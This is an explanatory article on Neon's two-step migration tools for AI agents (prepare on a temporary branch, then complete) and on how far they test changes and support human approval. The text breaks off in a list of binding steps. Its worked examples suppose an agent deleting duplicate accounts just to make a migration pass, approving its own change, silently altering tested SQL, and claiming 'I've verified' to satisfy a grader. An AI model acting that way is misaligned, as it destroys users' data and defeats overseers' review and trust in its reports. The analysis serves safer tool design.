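# Two-step database migration tools for AI agents: testing a change on a branch before applying it

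## Agents, schema migrations and database branches

An AI agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that another program runs for it. A two-step migration tool lets an agent test a change to a database's structure before applying it. The first step makes the change on a temporary copy of the database, and the second applies it to the real database or discards the change. The best-documented example comes from Neon, which hosts databases on the open-source system PostgreSQL. Neon provides a separate tool for each step, `prepare_database_migration` and `complete_database_migration`.

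A person could look at the result between the two calls and reject the change. Whether anyone does depends on the software around the agent, what the agent shows the user, and how carefully the user reads it.

### Schema migrations

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Its schema is the definition of those tables: their columns, the type of each column, and the rules that the data must satisfy. A schema migration is a change to that definition, usually in SQL, the standard language for such databases. PostgreSQL's *Modifying Tables*, a chapter of the system's manual, keeps such changes apart from changes to the data inside a table, and gives this example:

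```sql
ALTER TABLE products ADD COLUMN description text;
```

After this command every product has a description field. The field holds null, SQL's marker for a missing value, until somebody writes something into it. One more command reverses the change:

```sql
ALTER TABLE products DROP COLUMN description;
```

Using `DROP COLUMN` to undo the addition of a column returns the table to its original state if nobody has used the column in the meantime. Running the same command on a column that has held product descriptions for three years deletes the descriptions, and adding the column again only creates an empty one.

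Whether a migration is reversible depends on the data as well as the SQL. *Rollbacks and recovery*, part of the documentation for Prisma, a toolkit for managing database changes, uses the example of a developer who wants to remove a newly added `displayName` column from production. Dropping the column permanently deletes whatever users have stored there, so Prisma advises copying the data elsewhere first. Flyway, Redgate's migration tool, lets developers write an undo script for each migration. Redgate's *Undo migrations* warns that these scripts work for structure but much less well for data that a migration has destroyed, and tells users to keep tested backups as well.

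Existing data can also make a migration fail outright. PostgreSQL immediately checks a new rule against the existing rows and rejects the change if any row breaks it. Prisma's documentation describes a developer trying to make a `nickname` column compulsory, but the migration stops because three users have no nickname. The same migration might have passed on the developer's own machine, where the test data had no missing nicknames. This is why it helps to try a migration on a copy of the real data, which Prisma acknowledges its toolkit can't do yet.

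### Database branches

A database branch is a copy that starts with the schema and data the original had at the moment of branching, and changes to it don't affect the original. Creating a branch is quicker than exporting the whole database and loading it somewhere else, which is slow and expensive when the database is large. Neon uses copy-on-write, so a new branch shares its parent's stored data and saves only what changes afterwards. According to Neon's *The building blocks*, a branch is ready in seconds even for a large database, and it runs on its own computing resources, so a heavy test does not slow down production.

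The main branch is the one the migration is meant to change (named the parent branch in Neon's parameters). The temporary branch is a short-lived copy where the change runs first.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026), a benchmark for databases that support branching, describes how an agent might use branches to build a customer loyalty scheme. The agent opens a branch and adds a `tier` column to the customer table. It then opens a second branch from the first and fills in the column from each customer's payment history. Test queries show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent opens a third branch from the first and fills in the column using better thresholds. This time the tests pass. The agent merges the third branch into the main one, which never held the bad tiers, and deletes the first two.

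Agents seem to branch and roll back databases more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), a paper on redesigning data systems for agents, reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks.

Neon's storage also makes some otherwise irreversible changes recoverable. It keeps a history of every branch, so a user can open a new branch from an earlier point and recover a dropped table or deleted rows. This works only if somebody notices the loss while the history still includes a point before it happened.

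### The four parties to a tool call

Agents use Neon's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

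A tool call involves four parties. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. The client is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Zed. It connects the model to servers and may ask the user for approval before a tool call runs. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools, and Neon's server is the one that accesses the database. The user is the person who gave the agent its task. MCP's own documents, including its *Architecture overview*, call the application a "host" and use "client" for the component inside it that connects to one server, but in everyday use "client" means the whole application.

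The model never contacts the server directly. The client first asks the server for a list of its tools and places that list in front of the model together with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments. The client then sends the call to the server, receives the result and passes it back to the model, which either answers the user or calls another tool. For the product table, with the routine fields left out, the client's message to Neon's server might look like this:

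```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "prepare_database_migration",
    "arguments": {
      "projectId": "example-project",
      "databaseName": "shop",
      "migrationSql": "ALTER TABLE products ADD COLUMN description text;"
    }
  }
}
```

The argument names come from an early version of Neon's code, which the software security company Socket reproduces in a comparison of releases.

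The message that calls a tool has no field for the user's consent. It carries the tool's name, some arguments and technical details about the client, and it looks the same whether or not a person reviewed the SQL. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but does not prescribe how a client must provide for this. A server can ask the user a question through the client, using a protocol feature called elicitation, if the client supports it.

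### Tool descriptions

Each tool on the server's list comes with a tool description, text explaining what the tool does and when to use it. The model reads this text alongside the user's request. The protocol's formal schema, in a copy hosted by Docs.rs, likens the description to a "hint" to the model. The comparison is fair because a description can tell the model to stop and ask the user before going on, but no mechanism in the protocol makes the model comply.

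Tool descriptions still affect how agents behave on average, though they don't determine it in any given case. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* that a description both specifies the tool, as ordinary software documentation would, and acts as a prompt that steers the model. They examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions; 56% left the tool's purpose unclear. When a model rewrote the descriptions to fill the gaps, agents completed more tasks, by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they took about two thirds more steps, and their performance fell in roughly one in six cases.

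Neon saw a larger effect when it tested its own pair of tools. The company worried that a model would get confused by the more than 20 tools on the server and apply a migration with `run_sql`, which runs any SQL it receives, instead of testing the change on a temporary branch first. Its engineers wrote five test tasks, such as adding a description column to a table of posts, and set each to run 20 times. They checked that the main branch's schema was the same before and after each run. They also used a second language model to check that the agent's closing message matched a reference answer, which reported the change on the temporary branch and asked the user whether to commit it.

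About 60% of the tests passed with the first version of the two tools' descriptions. Neon then rewrote only the descriptions, and all of the tests passed.

The result is encouraging for people who write tool descriptions, but a score of 100% is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The server's code was the same at 60% as at 100%, so the code was not keeping the main branch safe. Neon ran the tests with Claude models on five short tasks. A different model, a long conversation or an impatient user could bring the failures back, and `run_sql` was still on the list of tools.

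### The two-step pattern and its possible uses

In the two-step pattern, the agent first makes a prepare call, which runs the migration on a temporary branch and returns an identifier. It later makes a complete call, which uses that identifier to apply the migration to the main branch or discard it. Neon had a first version of this eight days after Anthropic published MCP. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024) announced the server in *Neon's MCP Server is Here* on 3 December 2024, with 13 tools that included `start_database_migration` and `commit_database_migration`. Most of the others passed requests to Neon's existing API, but Gomes and Figueiredo designed the migration pair for agents. Neon gave the tools their present names on 19 December and first rewrote their descriptions on Christmas Day, according to its *Changelog*. The server still applies schema changes on a temporary branch, according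 to documentation that Neon updated in November 2026. The same page recommends the server for development and testing only and warns users never to connect it to a production database.

The pattern could provide a test of the change, a pause for a human decision, and a record of that decision. A tool can provide any one of these without the other two.

Running the SQL on a temporary branch, against a copy of the real data, exposes errors like the three missing nicknames where they do no harm. The agent can then read the error, correct the SQL and try again without a human present. But a successful run shows only that the database accepts the change. `DROP COLUMN description` will usually succeed on the branch even if the sales department still needs the descriptions.

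Someone who knows what the data is for has to decide that, and the gap between the two calls gives them time to do so. The pause works as a decision only if the agent stops, the user learns enough to judge the change, and a refusal keeps it off the main branch. An agent that makes the complete call without anyone else deciding has approved its own work, which may be called self-approval. Neon's launch post came close to describing this when it said the tools would hint to the agent that it should test the migration and commit it "as it sees fit".

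If something goes wrong, a team will want a record of which SQL ran, who agreed to it and what they had seen when they agreed. Conventional migration tools provide part of this record because they keep each migration as a file, which developers store with the rest of their code. Tool calls can also leave traces in the client's conversation history and the server's logs. A log entry for the call that completes the migration proves that a client sent the call, but it doesn't show whether a person approved the change unless the client or the server also recorded that decision.

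## What the first call does and what the test can show

The prepare call runs a migration on a temporary branch. According to the tool description, the agent should then check the result with its own query.

### From the SQL to a temporary branch

`prepare_database_migration` takes the migration's SQL, a Neon project ID and, optionally, the name of a database in that project. In an older copy of the server's code, hosted by the MCP server directory Glama, the server runs the SQL it receives and has no step for generating it. The agent's model therefore has to write the migration before the call, and if it has misunderstood the user, the mistake is already in the SQL when the test begins. The description that Neon's server sends to clients, reproduced in RNWY's directory entry *Neon*, says instead that the tool parses a request in ordinary language and generates the SQL itself.

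The server first requests a new branch from Neon without naming a parent, so Neon copies the project's default branch. According to Neon's *New default project setup* (2025), new projects come with a production branch as the default and a development branch as its child. On such a project, this version of the tool always tests on a copy of production, even if the developer meant to use the development branch.

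The temporary branch runs on its own computer, fixed at 0.25 compute units (Neon's measure of processing power and memory), while the default for production in the 2025 setup is 1 to 4 units. The time a migration takes on the temporary branch therefore doesn't reliably predict how long it will take on the main branch.

If the agent leaves out the database name, the server looks up a default, which may be the wrong one if the project has several databases. Altering a `users` table in the wrong database would probably fail because the table doesn't exist there, but creating a new table would succeed.

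The server then splits the SQL into statements and runs them as one transaction, so if any statement fails, PostgreSQL applies none of them and the branch's schema stays as it was. However, PostgreSQL doesn't allow certain commands inside a transaction, such as `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which builds an index while other users go on writing to the table. An agent therefore can't test this command with this version of the prepare call, even though Neon recommends it in another of its tool descriptions.

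If the SQL succeeds, the server generates a random migration ID and returns it with the temporary branch's name and ID and the result of the SQL. For an `ALTER TABLE` command, which produces no rows, that result is little more than an empty list. The response ends with instructions for the agent to test the migration with `run_sql`, verify that it meets "your requirements" and make the complete call "If satisfied". The tool description also requires the agent to ask for confirmation, but these instructions omit that step.

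Neon has since changed what the call returns. Developer notes for a later version, also on Glama, describe a server that keeps nothing in memory between the two calls. The first call returns the SQL and the branch IDs to the agent, which must pass them back in the second. On 20 November 2026, Neon also gave every tool a structured output format that clients can read and check.

If the SQL fails, the agent gets an error and no migration ID. In the older code, the migration tool also leaves the temporary branch in place, whereas the tool for tuning slow queries deletes its branch after an error. An agent that needs four migration attempts may therefore leave three unused branches.

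The guidance on errors is also confusing. According to the copy of the tool description on Glama, the tool retries the same operation once and then gives up, and the agent must not look for a workaround. The older code contains no retry, and a retry would rarely help, because the same SQL would run against the same data. By contrast, according to Neon's current documentation, errors from the `run_sql` tools include PostgreSQL's error code, details and a hint, so that the agent can correct the query and try again. Correcting the SQL is the main reason to have a temporary branch, but an agent that follows the migration tool's description exactly won't do it.

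### The suggested test

The description gives an example of a migration and a query to test it with. The migration adds a column for the time of each user's last login:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN last_login TIMESTAMP;
```

The agent should then look the column up on the temporary branch. A query equivalent to Neon's is:

```sql
SELECT data_type, column_name
FROM information_schema.columns
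WHERE column_name = 'last_login' AND table_name = 'users';
```

`information_schema` is a standard set of views that list a database's tables and columns. If the new column exists, the query returns one row with its name and type.

That row confirms that the statement ran, which the agent already knew because the prepare call would have returned an error if PostgreSQL had rejected it. The query does add information in a few cases. For example, `ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS` does nothing when the table already has a column of that name, and the query would then show whether the old column has a different type. The query can also mislead, because one PostgreSQL database can hold several tables called `users` in separate namespaces, and the query matches a column in any of them.

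The agent must also run the query on the temporary branch. In the code on Glama, the branch ID is an optional argument of `run_sql`, and queries without it run on the default branch. An agent that forgets the ID will look for `last_login` on the default branch and not find it, which is confusing but harmless. But if it forgets the ID when testing the migration by inserting a row, it writes test data into the main database. The description of `run_sql` includes instructions to pass the ID and to inform the user that the agent is using the temporary branch, but the server accepts calls without the ID.

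Neon shows the whole sequence in its guide for Claude Code. A user asks for a `created_at` column. The agent makes the prepare call, calls `run_sql` to verify the change, reports success and asks whether to commit the migration. Neon's guide for the Zed editor, updated in November 2026, shows the same steps and the same "Migration Result: Success" message.

The example migration in the Claude Code guide could give existing rows the wrong creation date. The agent says the column will automatically record when new rows are created. The usual way to do this is to set the column's default to `now()`, but PostgreSQL then also fills in existing rows with the time of the migration, so a customer who signed up in 2019 would appear to have joined then. The suggested query wouldn't detect this, because the column would exist and have the right type. It might be better to leave the column empty for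 old rows or copy the dates from somewhere else, but the agent can't learn from `information_schema` which of these the user wants.

### Two migrations on a table of one million users

The following two examples are illustrations with invented numbers. A shop has a `users` table with one million rows. In the first example, the user asks the agent to make sure that no two accounts share an email address, and the agent submits this migration:

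```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD CONSTRAINT users_email_key UNIQUE (email);
```

PostgreSQL searches the existing rows for duplicates and rejects the constraint on the temporary branch:

```text
ERROR:  could not create unique index "users_email_key"
DETAIL:  Key (email)=(ana@example.com) is duplicated.
```

The main branch is untouched, and the test has prevented a failed migration there. The error gives only one address, so the agent has to count the rest:

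```sql
SELECT email, count(*)
FROM users
GROUP BY email
HAVING count(*) > 1;
```

The query returns 37 addresses, each with two accounts. Some of these may belong to a customer who registered twice, and others to a couple who share a mailbox. Somebody at the shop has to decide what to do with them. An agent that only wants the migration to pass could put another statement in front of the constraint:

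```sql
DELETE FROM users a USING users b
WHERE a.email = b.email AND a.id > b.id;
```

This deletes the newer account of each pair. Both statements now succeed on the branch, and a query like those Neon suggests shows that the constraint is in place. The first attempt failed without doing any damage, but the agent's corrected migration passes the test and will delete 37 accounts if the agent applies it to the main branch.

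In the second example, the user asks the agent to remove columns that the shop no longer needs. The agent decides that `recovery_email` is one of them:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN recovery_email;
```

In fact, 400,000 users have entered a recovery address, and the recovery page for locked-out customers reads it. PostgreSQL immediately drops the column on the test branch. The agent adapts the suggested query to search `information_schema` for `recovery_email`, gets no rows, as expected for a dropped column, and reports success. If the same change were applied to the main branch, the recovery page would break at the next request and the addresses would be gone from the table.

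PostgreSQL guards against some losses of this kind. If a view in the database used `recovery_email`, the command would fail unless the agent added `CASCADE`, which would also drop the view. But PostgreSQL keeps no record of the queries in the shop's source code.

The test therefore catches SQL that fails on existing data but misses SQL that runs but does the wrong thing. PostgreSQL rejects a migration if the SQL is malformed, if it refers to a table that doesn't exist, if existing rows break a new rule, or if another object in the database depends on what the migration removes. It can't check whether the migration does what the user meant or whether it will break programs outside the database.

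A short addition to the SQL can turn a migration that fails with an error into one that silently changes data. If the agent limits the `name` column to 20 characters, PostgreSQL returns an error when any name is longer. If the agent adds `USING name::varchar(20)` to the command, PostgreSQL cuts the long names short without an error. Changing a price column from decimals to whole numbers alters the data even without such an addition. PostgreSQL rounds 19.99 to 20, and the suggested query correctly shows that the column now holds integers.

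The errors the test catches are also the less dangerous ones. PostgreSQL would have rejected the unique constraint on the main branch too, and the transaction would have left the data unchanged. Testing on a branch still avoids a failed attempt on the main database, perhaps during a release, and lets the agent correct its SQL first. But dropping the column and deleting the accounts do lasting harm, and both changes appear to succeed on the branch.

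Prisma describes the same weakness in ordinary migrations, which rest on the developer's unstated assumptions about the database. If an assumption is wrong, the usual migration system doesn't help, and Prisma argues that this matters more now that AI tools write and run migrations. Prisma is promoting its own migration system, but the recovery address is a fair example of the problem. The agent assumed that nobody used the column, and no step of the test checked this.

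### Stronger checks on the same branch

The temporary branch accepts any query, so an agent can do much more there than look up a column name.

One option is a second Neon tool, `compare_database_schema`, which Neon added in September 2025. It takes a project, a branch and a database, and returns the differences between the branch's schema and its parent's. The result is a diff, the format that programmers know from reviewing code, with a minus sign before each old line and a plus sign before each new one. For the dropped column it might contain this:

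```diff
 CREATE TABLE public.users (
     id integer NOT NULL,
-    email text NOT NULL,
-    recovery_email text
+    email text NOT NULL
 );
```

The `email` line appears twice only because it has lost its comma. The real change is the missing `recovery_email`, and a developer who knows the shop's code might recognise the name and object. The diff also shows side effects, even if the agent never mentioned them. For example, dropping a column removes every index that includes it, and those indexes would appear as deleted lines.

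A schema diff doesn't cover the data, so in the duplicate-email example it would show the new constraint but not the 37 deleted accounts. The diff also compares the branch with the parent's schema at the time it runs. If a colleague has altered the main branch since the prepare call, that change appears in the diff too, as if the migration had reversed it.

Neon built the tool for a different job. Neon (2025) announced it as a way to compare schemas and create migrations that cause no downtime. The description on RNWY instructs the model to turn the diff into SQL and run it on the parent branch with `run_sql`, asking the user before each query. An agent that is only checking a pending migration will also read these instructions, which give it a second way to change the main branch, without the complete call. The description of the prepare call doesn't mention the diff.

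The same text contains hints on which changes are slow or block other users. These are useful, but an agent should check them before repeating them. According to one, adding a column with the default `now()` makes PostgreSQL rewrite the whole table, but PostgreSQL stopped doing this in version 11.

Counting rows covers part of what a schema diff leaves out. The agent can run one query on both branches:

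```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM users;
```

For the migration that deletes duplicates, the row count is 1,000,000 on the main branch and 999,963 on the temporary branch. The migration was only supposed to add a rule, so the difference of 37 is a strong sign of a problem. For the dropped column, both branches return a million because no rows were deleted, so the agent needs `count(recovery_email)`, which counts the rows where the column has a value. On the main branch it returns 400,000, a strong sign that somebody uses the column. Comparing the sum of all prices before and after the migration would expose the rounding.

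The "before" count has to come from the main branch, because the prepare call creates the copy and changes it in a single step. On a busy database, the two counts may differ slightly just because customers signed up between them. Comparing totals is also safer than reading through the rows, because `run_sql` returns only the first 100 rows of a result by default, according to Neon's documentation, and 37 missing accounts in a million are unlikely to be among them.

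The application's tests can catch errors that the database doesn't detect. A developer connects a copy of the shop's software to the temporary branch and runs its test suite. A test that opens the account recovery page would fail because the column no longer exists. Neon (2025) has promoted Neon Testing, a community library by Mikael Lirbank that gives each test file a disposable database made from a Neon branch. To test a pending migration, the developer would have to create those databases from the temporary branch instead of the main one.

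This check depends on the shop having a test for the recovery page, and on which version of the software the developer tests. Suppose a migration renames a column from `content` to `body`, and the agent has already updated the code to match. The new code passes all its tests on the branch, but the old code is still serving customers and will fail once the main database changes, until the new release is live. Running both versions against the branch would show this.

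Where there are few tests, the agent can replay queries that the application really sends. A PostgreSQL extension, `pg_stat_statements`, collects the queries that a database has run and how often. Neon's server has a tool, `list_slow_queries`, that reads these statistics, and the agent can also search them directly:

```sql
SELECT calls, query
FROM pg_stat_statements
WHERE query ILIKE '%recovery_email%';
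```

The agent must run this search on the main branch, since customers haven't used the temporary one. If the search finds a query from the recovery page, the agent can run that query on the temporary branch and see it fail. An empty result is less informative, because the page may not have had a visitor since the statistics began, and a query that asks for all columns with `SELECT *` doesn't contain the name `recovery_email`.

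Replaying queries can also show whether a migration has made them slower. `explain_sql_statement` runs a query and returns PostgreSQL's plan for it. The plan shows, for example, whether a query that used to look up one user through an index now reads all million rows. The plan is a better guide than the running time because the branch runs on such a small computer. The temporary branch has no live traffic, so it doesn't reproduce the waits that occur when a migration needs a lock on a table that other users are reading or changing.

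*Neon*, the page for Neon's server in Anthropic's connector directory, lists both `compare_database_schema` and `explain_sql_statement`, so an agent that uses the server through Claude has access to both. But the only check requested in the prepare call's description uses `run_sql`, and an agent that follows the example there will query only `information_schema`.

### What Neon's own tests measure

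Neon began testing the prepare call with agents in January 2025, and the pass rate rose from about 60% to 100% after Neon rewrote the tool descriptions. These tests measure whether the agent picks the right tools in the right order, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it tests migrations well.

*prepare database migration.eval*, a copy of the test file published by the developer alexwohletz, has nine tasks, while Neon's own account mentions five. Four tasks add a column, two create an index, one renames a column, one changes a column's type, and one drops a column. Running each task 20 times gives 180 runs. Every reference answer begins with "I've verified that".

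Two scores decide the result. One compares the main branch's schema before and after the run. The other comes from a Claude model from October 2024, which compares the agent's last message with the reference answer. Neither score depends on whether the agent ran a query on the temporary branch, so an agent that skipped the check and wrote "I've verified" could get full marks.

The task of dropping a column is very similar to the second example above. The agent has to drop the `content` column from a table of posts. In a real blog, that column would probably hold the text of every post. In the reference answer, the agent says it has verified the drop and asks for approval, but doesn't mention the text. The scoring may even discourage a warning. An answer that matches the reference gets 1 point, and one that agrees with it but adds facts gets 0.8, so an agent could lose points by mentioning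 that the column still contained 5,000 articles. An agent that stopped to ask about the articles before making the prepare call would have taken "a completely different action", which scores 0.

This scoring makes sense for Neon, which mainly wanted to test whether agents choose the right tools. But all nine reference answers describe a migration that succeeded, so the tests don't cover what an agent does after an error like the one about duplicate emails. Testing how well agents check a migration would require some migrations that fail because of the data and others that succeed but destroy something, with a score for whether the agent noticed.

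## What the second call applies to the main database

The second call, `complete_database_migration`, runs the migration's SQL again, this time on the main branch, and then deletes the temporary branch. It copies nothing from the temporary branch to the main one. Neon's current README describes this step in one place as merging the changes and in another, more accurately, as applying the migration to the original branch.

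### Running the SQL again instead of merging

In the older code on Glama, the server runs the SQL on the temporary branch's parent, so the main branch keeps everything customers have written since the prepare call. If Neon replaced the main branch with the temporary one instead, a shop would lose every order placed between the two calls.

The complete call applies only the prepared migration and leaves out any other changes the agent made on the temporary branch. Suppose the agent prepares a migration that adds a `country` column to the `users` table. While testing, it notices that the column is empty and uses `run_sql` to fill it in from the billing addresses. A user who inspects the temporary branch now sees a country beside every name. But the complete call runs only the original `ADD COLUMN`, so the column on the main branch is empty. To get the result it tested, the agent has to make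 a new prepare call with both statements.

The same SQL can also have a different effect the second time. The function `now()` returns a later time, and a `DELETE` with a condition removes whichever rows match when it runs.

Google's Spanner database can make the agent's changes permanent without running them again. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, Spanner's MCP server has a `commit` tool that finalises a transaction in an existing session, using the latest token the database has issued. But the transaction has to stay open until then. In PostgreSQL, an open transaction that has altered a table usually blocks everyone else from using that table, which makes it a poor way to wait for a user who may take a long time to respond. A temporary branch can wait for hours without blocking anyone, but the SQL has to run twice.

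### From a stored migration to a stateless server

Neon has built the second call, which completes the migration, in two ways. In the original design, the server kept the SQL, database name and temporary branch details for each pending migration in its own memory, under the random migration ID. Both the input definitions on Glama and the early release in Socket's *@neondatabase/mcp-server-neon* show that the agent sent back only the ID. This design lasted about a year. Neon introduced the two migration tools in December 2024, and they still worked this way in code that includes `load_resource`, a tool Neon released on 29 December 2025.

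The second call sent only an ID, so the agent couldn't change the SQL, the database or the target branch between the calls. This was a simple form of binding, a technical guarantee that the server applies exactly what the agent tested and the user approved. However, a client asking the user to approve the second call had only the ID to display. The main branch could still change between the calls, and a pending migration had no expiry date.

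Storing the pending migration in the server's memory became unreliable when Neon moved the server to Vercel, a hosting service that runs code in short-lived functions. The two calls could then reach different copies of the server, and the copy that received the complete call might have no record of the migration, as Neon's *Vercel Migration Diary* explains. Neon therefore made the server stateless, so the agent has to carry the migration details from one call to the next in its conversation with the model. Neon's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for AI agents that work on the server's code, makes this a general rule for tools of this kind.

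The complete call now takes seven arguments:

| Argument | Purpose | Possible result of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| `migrationId` | Identifies the migration | The logs no longer link the two calls |
| `migrationSql` | The SQL to run | The main branch gets an untested change |
| `databaseName` | The database to change | The SQL runs in another database |
| `projectId` | The Neon project | The call fails, or reaches another project |
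| `temporaryBranchId` | The branch to delete | The server deletes somebody else's branch |
| `parentBranchId` | The branch to change | The change goes to production instead of development |
| `applyChanges` | Apply or discard | The server applies a migration that the user rejected |

A server could prevent some of these mistakes by checking the values against each other, for example by using Neon's API to confirm that one branch is the parent of the other. The diary doesn't describe any such checks.

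The server may not check that `migrationSql` matches the SQL it ran on the temporary branch. The tool description on RNWY calls for "The exact SQL from prepare step", but neither that description nor the diary mentions a comparison. The server no longer has its own copy of the SQL, and none of the seven arguments is a signature or hash of it. Unless the migration ID now encodes the SQL (in the older code it was random), the server seems to have nothing to compare the text with. In that case, the SQL in the two calls matches only if the model copies it accurately.

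Neon could have kept the stored migration when it moved to Vercel. The diary lists a Redis database for sessions and a PostgreSQL database for login tokens, and every copy of the server can reach both. A pending migration is a few lines of text, so either database could have held it.

### A migration that loses one clause

The following example again uses invented numbers. A shop with one million users is raising its prices, but customers who joined before 2026 will keep the old ones. The agent tests this migration:

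```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN price_plan text DEFAULT 'standard';
UPDATE users SET price_plan = 'legacy'
WHERE created_at < '2026-01-01';
```

On the temporary branch, 620,000 users end up on the legacy plan. The shop's own records give the same number, so the user approves. The agent then makes the complete call with this SQL:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN price_plan text DEFAULT 'standard';
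UPDATE users SET price_plan = 'legacy';
```

The `WHERE` clause is missing, so all one million users get the old prices. PostgreSQL accepts the SQL, the server confirms the migration, and a query shows that the new column exists and has the right type. The shop can repair the damage once somebody notices, because the sign-up dates are still in the table. If the clause had been missing from a `DELETE`, the shop would have to recover the rows from Neon's history.

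Models usually copy two lines of SQL correctly. Errors are more likely when the migration is 200 lines long, or when the client has summarised a long conversation and the exact SQL is no longer in the model's context. An agent can also change the SQL on purpose. In the earlier example with the `country` column, it might add the missing `UPDATE` to the complete call to fill the column. The main branch might then be as the user wants it, but the agent would have run a combination of statements that it never submitted to the prepare call.

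In Neon's original design, the complete call could not have applied either change to the main branch, because the server would have run its stored copy.

### The query-tuning pair

Neon's server has another pair of tools, `prepare_query_tuning` and `complete_query_tuning`, for speeding up slow queries. This pair resembles the migration pair but has always been less strict. In the older code, the prepare step creates a temporary branch, runs the slow query there and returns PostgreSQL's plan for it and the definitions of the tables involved. It doesn't test any improvement, so the agent has to think of one, usually an index, create it on the temporary branch with `run_sql` and measure the query again.

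The agent then sends an argument, `suggestedSqlStatements`, containing the statements to apply. The server has no record of which statements the agent tried, so it can't check whether these are the same ones. The agent must also send a tuning ID, but the older code never looks it up. According to the diary, Neon modeled the stateless version of the migration pair on this pair.

In the tuning pair, `applyChanges` defaults to false, which is safer because an agent that omits the argument changes nothing on the main branch. The migration pair requires the agent to choose true or false.

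Like the migration pair, the tuning pair can't run `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`. This matters more for tuning, because the usual improvement is a new index, and an ordinary `CREATE INDEX` blocks writes to the table until the index is built. The tool's description includes a warning that building an index can take a long time on a large table.

### Rejection and abandoned branches

If the user rejects a migration, the agent should make the complete call with `applyChanges` set to false. The server then deletes the temporary branch and leaves the main branch unchanged. Neon added this option with the stateless design. In the original version, the complete call could only apply the migration, so an agent had to use the separate `delete_branch` tool to discard a rejected one.

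An agent can easily skip the clean-up. The tuning pair's description requires the complete call even after a rejection, but the migration pair's description doesn't, and its list of next steps covers only what to do "If approved". An agent that accepts a "no" and moves on to the next task therefore leaves the branch behind. The branch also remains if the user closes the conversation without answering.

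Neon now gives the migration pair's temporary branches names such as `mcp-migration-2026-12-05T10-00-00`, so that people can recognise abandoned ones and see how old they are. Somebody still has to look for them, or write a script that deletes every branch with the `mcp-migration` prefix after a day or two. An old branch holds a copy of the main branch's data. If a customer asks the shop in March to erase an account, a forgotten branch from February still contains it.

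Rejecting a migration through the complete call carries a small risk, because the call deletes whichever branch the agent names in `temporaryBranchId`. If the agent confuses two IDs, the server might delete a colleague's development branch, even though the user declined any change. Checking that the branch's name starts with `mcp-migration-` would prevent most such accidents.

### When a statement fails on the main branch

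Suppose a migration contains three statements:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN country text;
UPDATE users SET country = 'unknown';
ALTER TABLE users ADD CONSTRAINT users_email_key UNIQUE (email);
```

In the older code, the complete call runs the migration's statements in one transaction, just as the prepare call does. If the constraint fails because two accounts share an address, PostgreSQL also undoes the new column and the update, and the agent gets an error. The transaction isn't in the diary's list of changes to the migration pair, so the stateless version probably works the same way.

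This protection can fail if the migration contains its own `COMMIT`. Many migration scripts include `BEGIN` and `COMMIT`, and an agent may write them out of habit. Neon warns that a `COMMIT` inside `run_sql_transaction` ends the transaction early, and in the older code the two migration tools run their SQL through the same function. With a `COMMIT` after the second statement above, the column would stay on the main branch even if the constraint failed. A retry would then fail at the first statement because the column already exists.

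Running everything in one transaction also makes other users wait longer. PostgreSQL locks the table when it adds the column, and the lock blocks even reads. Adding the column takes only a moment, but in the example PostgreSQL holds the lock until it has also updated a million rows and compared all the email addresses, and customers can't log in during that time. The agent could split the work into separate migrations, but a failure in the last one would then leave the earlier ones applied.

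After a failure, the older code never reaches the step that deletes the temporary branch. The agent can use the branch to investigate the failure, but must then delete it itself.

If the SQL succeeds on the main branch but the deletion then fails, the agent gets an error even though the migration has been applied. In the tuning pair, the server logs the steps it has completed but leaves the log out of the error message. An agent that assumes the migration failed might tell the user that nothing has changed, or try again. Repeating `ADD COLUMN` is harmless because PostgreSQL rejects a duplicate column, but running a statement that raises all prices by 10% twice raises them by 21% in total. After any error from the complete call, the agent should therefore check the main branch before doing anything else.

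### Changes to the main branch between the calls

A test on a branch is valid for the data as it was when Neon created the branch. The following invented timeline returns to the shop that wants every account to have its own email address:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30 | Staff resolve the last of the 37 duplicate addresses on the main branch |
| 10:00 | The prepare call adds the unique constraint to a temporary branch without errors, and the agent asks for approval |
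| 11:20 | A customer who has forgotten an old account registers again with the same address |
| 13:05 | Another customer does the same |
| 14:00 | The user approves, and the agent makes the complete call |

The complete call fails. At 11:20 the constraint existed only on the temporary branch, so nothing on the main branch stopped the new duplicates. PostgreSQL rolls back the transaction, and the staff have two more pairs of accounts to resolve. The agent then has to make a new prepare call, because the old branch still contains the data from 10:00.

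This failure is inconvenient but safe. The outcome is worse if the migration also deletes the newer account of each pair. Suppose the staff skip the work at 09:30, and the agent tests the migration with that deletion included. At 10:00 it deletes 37 accounts on the temporary branch. The user checks all 37 and approves. At 14:00 the same SQL deletes 39 accounts on the main branch, including two that nobody has checked, and adding the constraint succeeds.

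The agent can avoid this by naming the accounts:

```sql
DELETE FROM users WHERE id IN (100482, 233917, 518260);
```

If the statement lists all 37 IDs, it can't delete the two new accounts. Those accounts would make the constraint fail, and PostgreSQL would undo the deletion as well.

The pause for approval is part of the problem, because the main branch can change while a user spends four hours checking the accounts. If the user had approved at 10:01, the migration would have done what the test showed.

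### What binding requires

Neon's original design bound the SQL but ignored the state of the main branch. A server that wanted to bind both could work as follows:

1. Store or sign the plan. During the prepare call, the server writes down the SQL, the database and the target branch. It can keep this record in a database and give the agent an ID. If it has to be stateless, it can return the whole record with a signature, calculated from the text and a secret key that only the server has. The agent sends both back, and the server calculates the signature again. If the agent has changed a single character, the signatures don't match.
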